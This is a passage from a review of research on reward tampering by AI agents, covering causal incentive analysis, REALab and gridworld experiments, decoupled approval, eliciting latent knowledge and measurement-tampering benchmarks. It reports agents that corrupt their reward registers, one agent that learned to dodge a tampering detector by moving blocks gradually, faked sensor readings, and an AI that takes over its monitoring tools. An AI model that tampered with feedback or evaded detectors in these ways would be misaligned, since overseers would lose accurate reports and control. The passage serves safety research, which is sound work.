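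A belief state has meaning only in relation to the model that produced it. Suppose the reward function uses the first number in the belief state as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and after retraining, another might represent the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. The reward would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although nothing in the warehouse had changed.

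An agent can plan for changes to its predictive model or ignore them, as it can with changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private. Under these assumptions, they claim, an agent that plans for changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, and so could resist improvements to it. An agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

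Basing reward on the agent's beliefs prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. If it interprets some of them incorrectly, the agent may look for situations that produce those beliefs. Because the agent has no motive to alter its model, its beliefs keep a stable relation to the world, so designers could in principle interpret them, though doing so in practice is a separate research problem. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed the task, since a belief state can't contain information that the agent's history lacks.

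According to the 2019 version, an agent rewarded for its beliefs gains nothing by deceiving itself, because it chooses actions by what it now believes will happen. If it considers altering its memory so that it will later believe there are ten diamonds, it predicts no extra diamonds. This is true only if "the agent" means the predictive model and the part that chooses actions together. For the part that chooses actions, the model is part of the environment, and in practice that part often finds plans that exploit errors in the model and then fail in reality. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because an agent that fools itself usually becomes ineffective.

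### How far the diagrams reach

For each kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues found at least one design without the harmful incentive, and many of these designs can work together. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes remedies that use something the agent has already observed from those that use a hidden variable. Designs that use the current reward function or model must handle later changes to it. Designs that rely on a hidden variable, such as the user's real wishes, are harder to specify and take more computation.

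The same rule has since helped researchers analyse other designs. *MONA* (2025) studies an agent trained to choose each action only for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Unlike an ordinary learner, which has an incentive to control every later state and reward, this agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no path leads from its action to anything later that counts. This removes the motive for tampering that takes several steps to pay off, though the agent may still have a motive to influence the approval in a single step. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places the work on tampering within a wider family of causal models that researchers have also used to define honesty, deception and manipulation.

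*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes what an ideal agent would gain from what an actual agent is trying to do. An incentive exists if an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, while an intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The graphical rule still helps with intentions, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the diagrams as descriptive and argues that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it never enters the agent's decision problem. Everitt and colleagues concede that behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance, but they defend the study of incentives as a guide to agents more capable than anyone can yet build.

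*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent treats the process that sets its goal, including the people involved, as part of the environment to shape. That is true of the standard agent and the agent that bypasses the user, but not of the agent that ignores changes, whose weakness is that it is indifferent to the process.

Everitt and colleagues usually assume that one diagram describes both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, since a capable agent should eventually learn the general structure of its environment. But an agent's beliefs can change late. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that has no chance to tamper during training but later comes to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. It may then behave very differently once it can take control of that mechanism. Designers who based their diagram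 on its behaviour in training would have left out the path by which it could tamper.

The diagrams also assume that the agent acts and observes through well-defined channels and that time passes in discrete steps it can't alter, which may not be true of an embedded agent. The 2019 version considers what would happen if the agent could control how its steps were counted. The agent might get more reward by packing extra steps into the periods when its reward was high. No node in the diagrams stands for the clock, so no path through them would show this incentive.

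## Tests in simulated worlds, 2017 to 2026

Causal diagrams show when an ideal agent could gain by tampering. A real learning agent first has to discover the opportunity, and its training algorithm also affects what it does next. Starting in 2017, researchers built simulated worlds in which learning agents could tamper with their own feedback.

### Small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduces a set of worlds laid out like chessboards, each built around one safety problem. It proposes them as minimal checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one.

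Several of the worlds involve feedback or control that the agent can get around. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one in which the agent's job is to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered, which is input tampering. In another, the agent receives a penalty of 30 for crossing a certain tile, but only if a supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists an observed reward of 47 and an intended reward of 17 for crossing it unsupervised. A third world has a tile that may freeze the agent and a button that disables the tile. The observed and intended rewards are always equal there, so researchers have to judge safety from the agent's behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes a fourth, in which the agent has to reach some gold, and drinking whisky on the way makes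 all its later actions unreliable.

In the worlds with two rewards, the agent trains on one and researchers judge it by the other. Kumar and colleagues find it unclear how training on the first reward should teach the agent to maximise the second.

*AIXIjs* (2017) is a simulation that runs computable approximations of AIXI on small grids. One of its demonstrations contains a blue tile that sets all the agent's later rewards to about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added three variants. Their agents are "partially embedded", because parts such as the reward function belong to the environment and the rest of the agent stays outside it. The four tiles had these effects:

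- The first replaced the reward signal with the maximum.
- The second replaced the reward function, so that every state earned the maximum.
- The third replaced the agent's observations, so that it saw gold all around it.
- The fourth replaced the function that produces observations, with the same result.

The agents used all four tiles. Those with little computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead tampered consistently. Majha and colleagues give no rates. Their agents knew the whole layout from the start except for the position of the legitimate reward, and no honest plan could earn as much as the $10^{16}$ available from tampering. The experiments therefore confirm that a planner will take such a reward if it can see it, but they provide little evidence about how an agent would discover one.

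### A reward stored in two blocks

The blue tile changes the reward because programmers wrote a rule for it. Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to follow from ordinary physics instead. Their platform, REALab, is a three-dimensional world in which the agent controls a figure that can walk and pick things up. The world has no separate reward channel, and all feedback travels through registers, physical objects that store a number in their position.

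The main kind of register consists of a base block and an offset block. The system writes a number by placing the offset block that distance from the base block's original position, and reads it by measuring the current distance between the two blocks.

Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the system writes a reward of 1, which puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 21, the register reads 21 only until the next write moves the block back to the correct position. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −20, the register also reads 21, but the corruption is permanent. The system still measures from 0 when it writes, so a reward of 1 will read as 21 from then on.

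Corruption is easy to measure in REALab because the simulator has access to both the number written and the number read. The difference between them is close to zero unless something has disturbed the blocks.

A program called the feedback provider stands in for the supervisor. It may read instruments that the agent can't read and that measure the true state of the world, such as the number of apples collected. These instruments also store their values in physical registers, so an agent can corrupt what the supervisor sees as well as the supervisor's answer.

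The formal counterpart of REALab is the corrupt feedback MDP. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also submits a query $K_t$. The provider answers, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted version of the answer:

$$D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t),\qquad \tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1}).$$

The agent's designers choose the feedback function $\delta$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action taken and $\delta$ is the reward function, but a query can also be about an action the agent hasn't taken. The corruption function $c$ is part of the environment. In REALab it follows from the physics, so nobody has to write it down.

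### What three kinds of learner did

The main test was a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie around a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a second room with a large apple worth 10, and taking this apple ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. The one that learned from rewards ignored the apples and went straight to the registers to move them. Moving a register changed its observed reward by far more than any apple could.

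A second agent learned to copy a skilled demonstrator. Its register showed what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. In theory, the agent could have fixed the register at one value to make the demonstrator easier to predict, but it collected apples instead. Accidental knocks still corrupted the feedback, because the register stored each of the demonstrator's actions as a whole number, and moving a block by one unit could turn one action into another. The agent earned about half as much with feedback through registers as with secure feedback.

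The third agent learned from value advice, in which the provider scores each action by the value of its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the agent only has to maximise the next score. It collected apples as intended until its route brought it next to a register, then picked the register up and carried it around. It had no reason to look for a register, since any gain from reaching one would come several steps later.

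### Taking one action and asking about another

Uesato and colleagues tried to remove the remaining motive to tamper with a method called decoupled approval. Approval is a score for an action that reflects the supervisor's preferences, including preferences about the action's later effects. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, asks for a score for the second, and learns only from that score.

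One of their examples has two actions. The supervisor gives the honest action an approval of 1 and the tampering action an approval of 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. An agent that always asks about the action it takes receives 1 for the honest action and 10 for the tampering action, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the feedback a decoupled agent receives if it currently chooses each action half the time.

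| Action it asks about | Answer if it acts honestly | Answer if it tampers | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering raises both rows equally, so the honest action keeps its lead of 1.

The general argument concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ to make well-scored actions more likely. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the action asked about and $s'$ the next state. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds an amount that depends on the state but not on the question:

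$$c(s',k,d)=d+c_{s'}.$$

The expected update is then proportional to

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]\\
&\quad=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, and the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor of that product is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

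$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\sum_k\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The remainder is the update the agent would have made without corruption. If the agent had asked about the action it took, $k$ would equal $a$, so the corruption and the gradient would depend on the same draw and the product step would fail.

The method works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering. It removes the reward for tampering but doesn't penalise it, so an agent may still knock a register over by accident. Large corruptions cancel on average but still make individual updates noisy.

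The cancellation can fail if an action raises the feedback only for questions about that same action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose the tampering action adds 10 only to answers about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability $p$. Those answers then average $10p$, while answers about honesty stay at 1, so tampering looks better once $p$ is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they haven't proved it. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and even REALab doesn't fully satisfy it.

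The guarantee also requires the supervisor's approval to be accurate. This is harder than in ordinary training, because the supervisor has to judge actions whose results never appear.

### A correlation that brings the motive back

Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, and found that drawing the two actions independently was not enough. Both draws depend on the agent's policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often.

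Suppose the policy acts honestly 90 per cent of the time in one period and tampers 90 per cent of the time in the next, with the same approvals and the same corruption of 10 as in the table. The average corruption is 1 in the first period and 9 in the second. Ninety per cent of questions about honesty fall in the first period, so their answers average $1+0.9\times1+0.1\times9=2.8$. Ninety per cent of questions about tampering fall in the second, so their answers average $0+0.1\times1+0.9\times9=8.2$. Honesty scores 1 higher than tampering within each period, but pooling the periods makes tampering look better by 5.4.

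The fix is to make each update larger when its question was unlikely to be asked. Both periods then count equally for both actions, and honesty again has the higher average, 6 to 5. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the learned differences between actions converge to the differences in true approval.

Each Q-learning version ran 100 times in the two-action world. The corrected version favoured the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15, and the agent that asked about its own actions in none. A causal diagram of a single step would not show this problem, because the question has no effect on the corruption.

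Uesato and colleagues also tested the policy gradient version of decoupled approval in 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80 per cent of what its supervisor could earn. Decoupled approval succeeded in every world, compared with 35 per cent for the same algorithm without decoupling.

### Tampering rates in REALab

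For the Unlock Door task, Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number written and the number read ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
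| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its rate of 6 per cent shows roughly how often agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval, which already accounts for later consequences. This cut tampering from 78 per cent to 26 or 18 per cent, and decoupling then removed most of the remaining excess. In a second task, every approval agent tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling, perhaps because the supervisor had been trained to disapprove of tampering. The figures are averages over just two training runs per agent, though Uesato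 and colleagues report that the runs differed little, except for the agents with ordinary rewards.

The simulated supervisor was also unusually good, because it was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The experiment therefore tested whether good advice remains effective when sent through an insecure channel, but not whether people could give such advice.

The tampering detector was another neural network, trained on examples of tampering and of honest work. It penalised the agent for suspicious behaviour and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50 per cent. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

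Designers who saw only the detector's output might conclude that the penalty had worked. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with a method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. Designers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the agent.

### Keeping the reward process out of reach

Decoupled approval lets the agent reach its feedback but removes the benefit of changing it. The alternative is to isolate the feedback from the agent. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a computer security problem, in which designers put barriers around the reward process and add checks that reveal interference. If the barriers hold, the secure feedback assumption is true, and designers can use any learning algorithm without a theory of how feedback gets corrupted.

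A personal assistant's job is to talk to the person who rates it, so no barrier can separate them. The size of an agent's actions also matters. A robot that controls individual motors would need a long and unlikely sequence of movements to reach a cable, but if its actions are instructions such as "clear that shelf", a single one could set off the whole sequence. Barriers may also be better at preventing large, lasting changes than small ones. Stopping an agent from replacing a rating system is easier than stopping it from choosing a good moment to ask for a rating.

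Offline training isolates the reward process in time: the agent learns from records that already exist, so nothing it does can change the feedback in them. This protection lasts for one round of training. Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. If the warehouse robot learns each night from that day's records, its behaviour on Tuesday can influence the ratings it learns from on Tuesday night. Offline training also doesn't remove the effects of earlier tampering from the records. If somebody once knocked the camera and the reward went up, the robot may learn that knocking the camera increases the reward.

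### A reward that can pay only so much

In the REALab experiments, a standard agent could get far more reward by tampering than by doing its task. One possible remedy is to limit how much reward the agent can get. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a "homeostatic" reward, modelled on the relief an animal gets from eating when it is hungry.

The agent has three needs, each between 0 and 1: to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view, picking up an object or opening a door relieves the matching need. The agent's total "drive" is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its reward for relief is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

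$$D(h)=h_1^2+h_2^2+h_3^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}).$$

When these rewards are added up over an episode, everything between the first drive and the last cancels:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le D_0=3\times0.5^2=0.75.$$

So the agent cannot earn more than 0.75 from relief in one episode. It also receives a reward of up to 1 for completing its task.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the reward function reads a false state of need. The best policy uses this reset once or twice and then completes the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks. An agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75. The best successful plans earned at least 1.46 at the settings used to test the reset.

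The agents learned with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. In both tasks, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. The table gives the number of training runs in which the agent learned to complete the task reliably.

| Task | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, four settings | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
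| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In one DoorKey setting, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the relief reward raised this to 20, and making the reset available lowered it to 1.

Metoyer warns against concluding that the agents learned to tamper, because their choices stayed close to random. At the slower rate of need growth, they pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, whereas an agent choosing uniformly among the seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. They still kept their needs low and earned 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum relief reward. Metoyer's untested explanation is that near-random behaviour already earns almost all of the relief reward, and that this frequent reward then masks the rare reward for reaching the goal.

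A small charge for each press changed the outcome:

| Charge per press | Successful DoorKey runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted three successes at a charge of 0.1. On a simplified grid, an ideal agent would stop pressing at any charge above about 0.011.

These agents failed for a different reason from the earlier ones. With the blue tile or the REALab blocks, neglecting the task was the best way to earn observed reward, so an ideal agent would have neglected it too. In Metoyer's worlds, agents that neglected the task earned less observed reward than they could have. On the simplified grid at the slower growth rate, access to the reset was worth only 0.012 to an ideal agent, which would have seemed little cause for concern in an analysis of incentives alone, but the learners gave up a task reward of nearly 1.

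The closest parallel Metoyer knows of is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where training locked language models into strategies that earned reward before they had discovered safer ones. In the task with the absent supervisor, though, the exploit also earned more observed reward. Yuri Burda and colleagues had earlier given an agent a reward, with no upper limit, for encountering things it couldn't predict. Letting the agent change the channel on a noisy television drastically slowed its learning. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a related failure in the game Snake, where Q-learning agents could develop "addictive" policies.

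Metoyer tested one algorithm with almost unchanged settings. He did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed nearly random. A bug kept door openings from affecting the reward during the first episode of each of the 16 parallel simulations, and its effect on the results is unknown. He recorded his predictions before each of the later rounds of experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that a form of reward gaming would carry over from DoorKey to KeyCorridor. In DoorKey, when needs grew quickly, many agents without a reset spent their episodes dropping a key and picking it up again. In KeyCorridor, only one of 80 agents still averaged more than five pick-ups per episode by the end of training, and it still completed the task.

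### From small worlds to large ones

The amount of tampering in a simulation depends partly on where its builders place objects. In REALab, agents can complete every task without noticing the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover that they could move the registers, so the experimenters adjusted the distance. A tampering rate of 78 per cent therefore applies to one arrangement of the room, and a rate of zero could simply mean that the agent never went near the registers. A personal assistant would find opportunities to tamper more easily, because its job requires it to predict how its user will react, and it could use the same predictions to manipulate her.

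REALab also allows only a few kinds of tampering. An agent can shift its feedback for one step or permanently, but it can't increase it only for certain actions. Each register holds one number, so REALab can't test designs that need a copy of the whole reward function. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard a design's failure in REALab as a strong warning, but success as only weak evidence that the design prevents tampering.

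Simulated supervisors can also give more feedback than a person realistically could. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their agents for roughly 100 million steps, with a score for every step. A person giving one score per second would need more than three years without a break to score that many steps.

Kumar and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an AI system runs a large company and its owners come to rely on automated tools to monitor it. The system earns its reward honestly until it can take control of those tools. An agent's circumstances don't change this way in short episodes set in a single room. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with good safeguards would still tamper in a situation the safeguards didn't cover.

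## Detecting faked measurements, 2021 to 2026

Experimenters can see when an agent tampers in a simulated world, but outside simulation, designers may have only sensor readings to rely on. If those readings show a success that didn't happen, the agent's model of the world may still contain information that the success was faked, because the model has to account for the tampering to predict the readings. Since 2021, researchers have looked for ways to extract that information.

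### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates it. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate some of these forecasts, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast this model rates highest.

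The system scores its plans with a rating model it already has, much like a current-RF agent, so it has no reason to alter the ratings. But the ratings depend only on the video, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a false picture in front of the camera scores as high as one that keeps the diamond safe. This is input tampering, which the search does not penalize.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, since a capable enough system might fool all the cameras at once. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

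Their alternative is to use the predictor's internal calculations. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, something in those calculations must reflect the tampering. They propose a "reporter", a second output that draws on the calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. They call the problem of training a reporter to answer honestly "eliciting latent knowledge". Hibbard's model-based utility and Everitt and colleagues' belief-based rewards face the same problem, since both have to interpret an agent's model to score it.

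### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues argue that the obvious method, training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, may not keep it honest in harder cases, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

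The "direct translator" computes the person's variable from the predictor's. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and reports which place that point belongs to. The "human simulator" takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Can people label it reliably? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
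|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a theft | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tampers clumsily and people notice | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tampers and people can't tell | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where nobody can supply a reliable label. Mistaken labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If a trick fools the labellers in 10 cases out of 1,000, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 990.

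Designers could get labels for harder cases by asking one person to operate the vault and try to fool the others. She knows what she did, so she can label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. If she exploits one and an observer checks only three others, the observer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that imitates that observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right, but would still miss a weakness that no person would think of.

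AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that they can label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training might give the predictor knowledge far more efficiently than any explanation could give it to people. The predictor would then still know things that people don't, in cases beyond those they had learned to label.

Training might not produce the human simulator; Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure.

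### Penalising reporters that read too late

If designers can't use the labels to tell the two reporters apart, they might still be able to use how the reporters work. One proposal penalises a reporter for the computation it does itself, plus the computation needed to produce whatever it reads from the predictor.

Suppose the predictor needs 100 units of computation to finish its forecast of the video, and has represented the theft after 40. The direct translator can read the theft at that point and use 5 more units to turn it into an answer, for a total of 45. The human simulator has to wait for the whole video, because a late clue, such as a tear in the false picture in front of the camera, could change what people believe. If it also uses 5 units on its answer, its total is 105, so training with the penalty should favor the translator.

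Christiano and colleagues respond with a case in which a more careful thief first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody could ever notice. If the predictor represents the tampering after 20 units, it has by then established that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so takes 25 units to answer "yes", less than the honest translator needs. In the training cases, what people believe is true, so this shortcut never produces a wrong answer there, and training may select it if it ever saves time.

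Another proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, which makes its answers vary widely without making them more honest.

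Christiano and colleagues found no proposal that survived every counterexample, though several proposals narrow the conditions under which training favours a bad reporter. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Four datasets with faked measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built the first experimental version of the problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They narrowed it to cases where several measurements check the same outcome, because an agent that tries to fake all of them and fails with one leaves evidence. They give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant. If designers could detect tampering with the meters, they could train the system not to do it, and would then know whether the plant was generating electricity.

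The benchmark has four datasets for language models. Each case consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | Three checks on the contents | Whether the diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | An AI system's plan to meet a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Whether the company really has the money |
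| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional instructions for rewriting it | Three properties of the rewritten passage | Whether the passage meets the last condition |
| Function correctness | A program, its purpose and some tests | The result of each test | Whether the program is correct |

Roger and colleagues built the false measurements into the data, so no agent tampered with anything. For the stories, GPT-4 wrote the texts and judged both the auditor's findings and the true outcome.

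Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. In about 8,000 of the untrusted cases, all three checks correctly report a diamond ("real positives"). In 2,000, all three report a diamond even though it is gone ("fake positives"). In 7,000, all three report no diamond, and in the other 3,000 the checks disagree.

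A detector may learn from the texts, the measurements and which cases are trusted, but it never gets the true outcome of an untrusted case. Asking a large language model for the truth would work on at least some of these datasets, but Roger and colleagues do not allow this. They expect that in cases beyond human understanding, the model would report what people would believe, as the human simulator does.

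Most of their detectors start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, including the false ones. This model plays the part of the predictor. The most successful technique overall, "probing for evidence of tampering", then fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim T\cup U^{i}}\big[\text{BCE}(M_{\phi}(x),\,z(m))\big].$$

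Here $x$ is the text, $m$ the measurements, $T$ the trusted set and $U^i$ the untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. The target $z$ is 1 if all the measurements agree and 0 if they don't. BCE is a penalty that grows as the probe's output $M_\phi(x)$ moves away from the target. So the probe learns to tell trusted cases from half-failed attempts at tampering. It should also flag a fully successful attempt if that looks similar to a half-failed one inside the model.

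Two other techniques are "dirtiness probing" and "probing after concept erasure". The first separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that the fakes will look stranger than the real positives. The second removes from the model's internal numbers whatever linearly indicates that all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set in the hope that the probe will use the true outcome instead.

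### Scores against the ceiling

The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. If it gives two real positives 0.9 and 0.6 and two fakes 0.7 and 0.2, the real one ranks higher in three of the four pairs, for a score of 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Roger and colleagues set a ceiling for comparison by training detectors with the true outcomes of the untrusted cases.

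Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later reran part of the benchmark. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), their paper, reports that probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on the stories in 2023. The second column below shows how well the underlying models predicted the individual measurements, on the same kind of scale.

| Dataset | Predicting measurements | Probing for evidence of tampering | Against the ceiling |
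|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.95 | At most 0.05 below |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | 0.86 | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Better than simple baselines | Well below |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | Worse than simple baselines | Well below |

Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to the ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that four do. No score can exceed 1, so a score of 0.95 is at most 0.05 below the ceiling, whichever statement is right.

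The two datasets with the worst results lack the evidence that the probe needs. A program with an ordinary bug passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests doesn't indicate tampering. Roger and colleagues are unsure whether to blame the techniques or the datasets, but either way they expect their techniques to fail in some important real cases.

Roger and colleagues also didn't test the detectors against an agent trained to evade them, and such an agent defeated the detector in REALab. Training could leave the probe with too few examples, because an agent penalised for inconsistent measurements will make fewer partly failed tampering attempts. They suggest that people could write such examples instead.

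### Later results

Daniels and colleagues tried a method that doesn't use the measurements on untrusted cases. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted data, where "the diamond is there" and "the checks report a diamond" are always true together, and trains them to disagree on the untrusted cases. If designers assume that at least a tenth of 1,000 untrusted cases are fakes, the method finds the 100 cases where the classifiers disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. One classifier should end up predicting whether the checks report a diamond, and the other whether the diamond is there.

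On the diamond programs, this method came within 0.01 of the score from probing for evidence of tampering. On the stories, it did much better than the simple baselines, but the probe still scored highest. In the rerun, the probe reached 0.985 and 0.961, well above the 2023 figures. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how they trained the underlying models explain the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. The rerun covered only the two datasets on which the probe had already done well, so it doesn't show progress on the other two.

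Their method could in principle catch an agent that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. But it is sensitive to the assumed share of fakes. They assumed at least 10 per cent, which was roughly the true share, but designers in a real case wouldn't know the true share. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

Work on similar tasks has had mixed results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw truthful answers from language models using no labels, or labels only for easy questions. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature of the data, the training sets were balanced, and every question had an answer that the model could give. They built datasets without these advantages and found that no method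 did reliably well on any of them, and that combining methods helped only partly. The first challenge, data in which truth is not the most prominent feature, is close to the human simulator problem, since what people would believe may be more prominent than what is true.

Other researchers train a model to hide information, so that they know it is there. *MechELK* (2026) describes one such test, in which models are trained to answer 1,200 factual questions wrongly while retaining the right answers internally. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, but deny knowing it. Many of their techniques helped an auditor guess the secret better than simple baselines did. The most effective ones started the model's reply for it and let it continue. This problem is easier than the guarded diamond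 in one respect, because people can readily understand the secret and put it into words.

### What success would require

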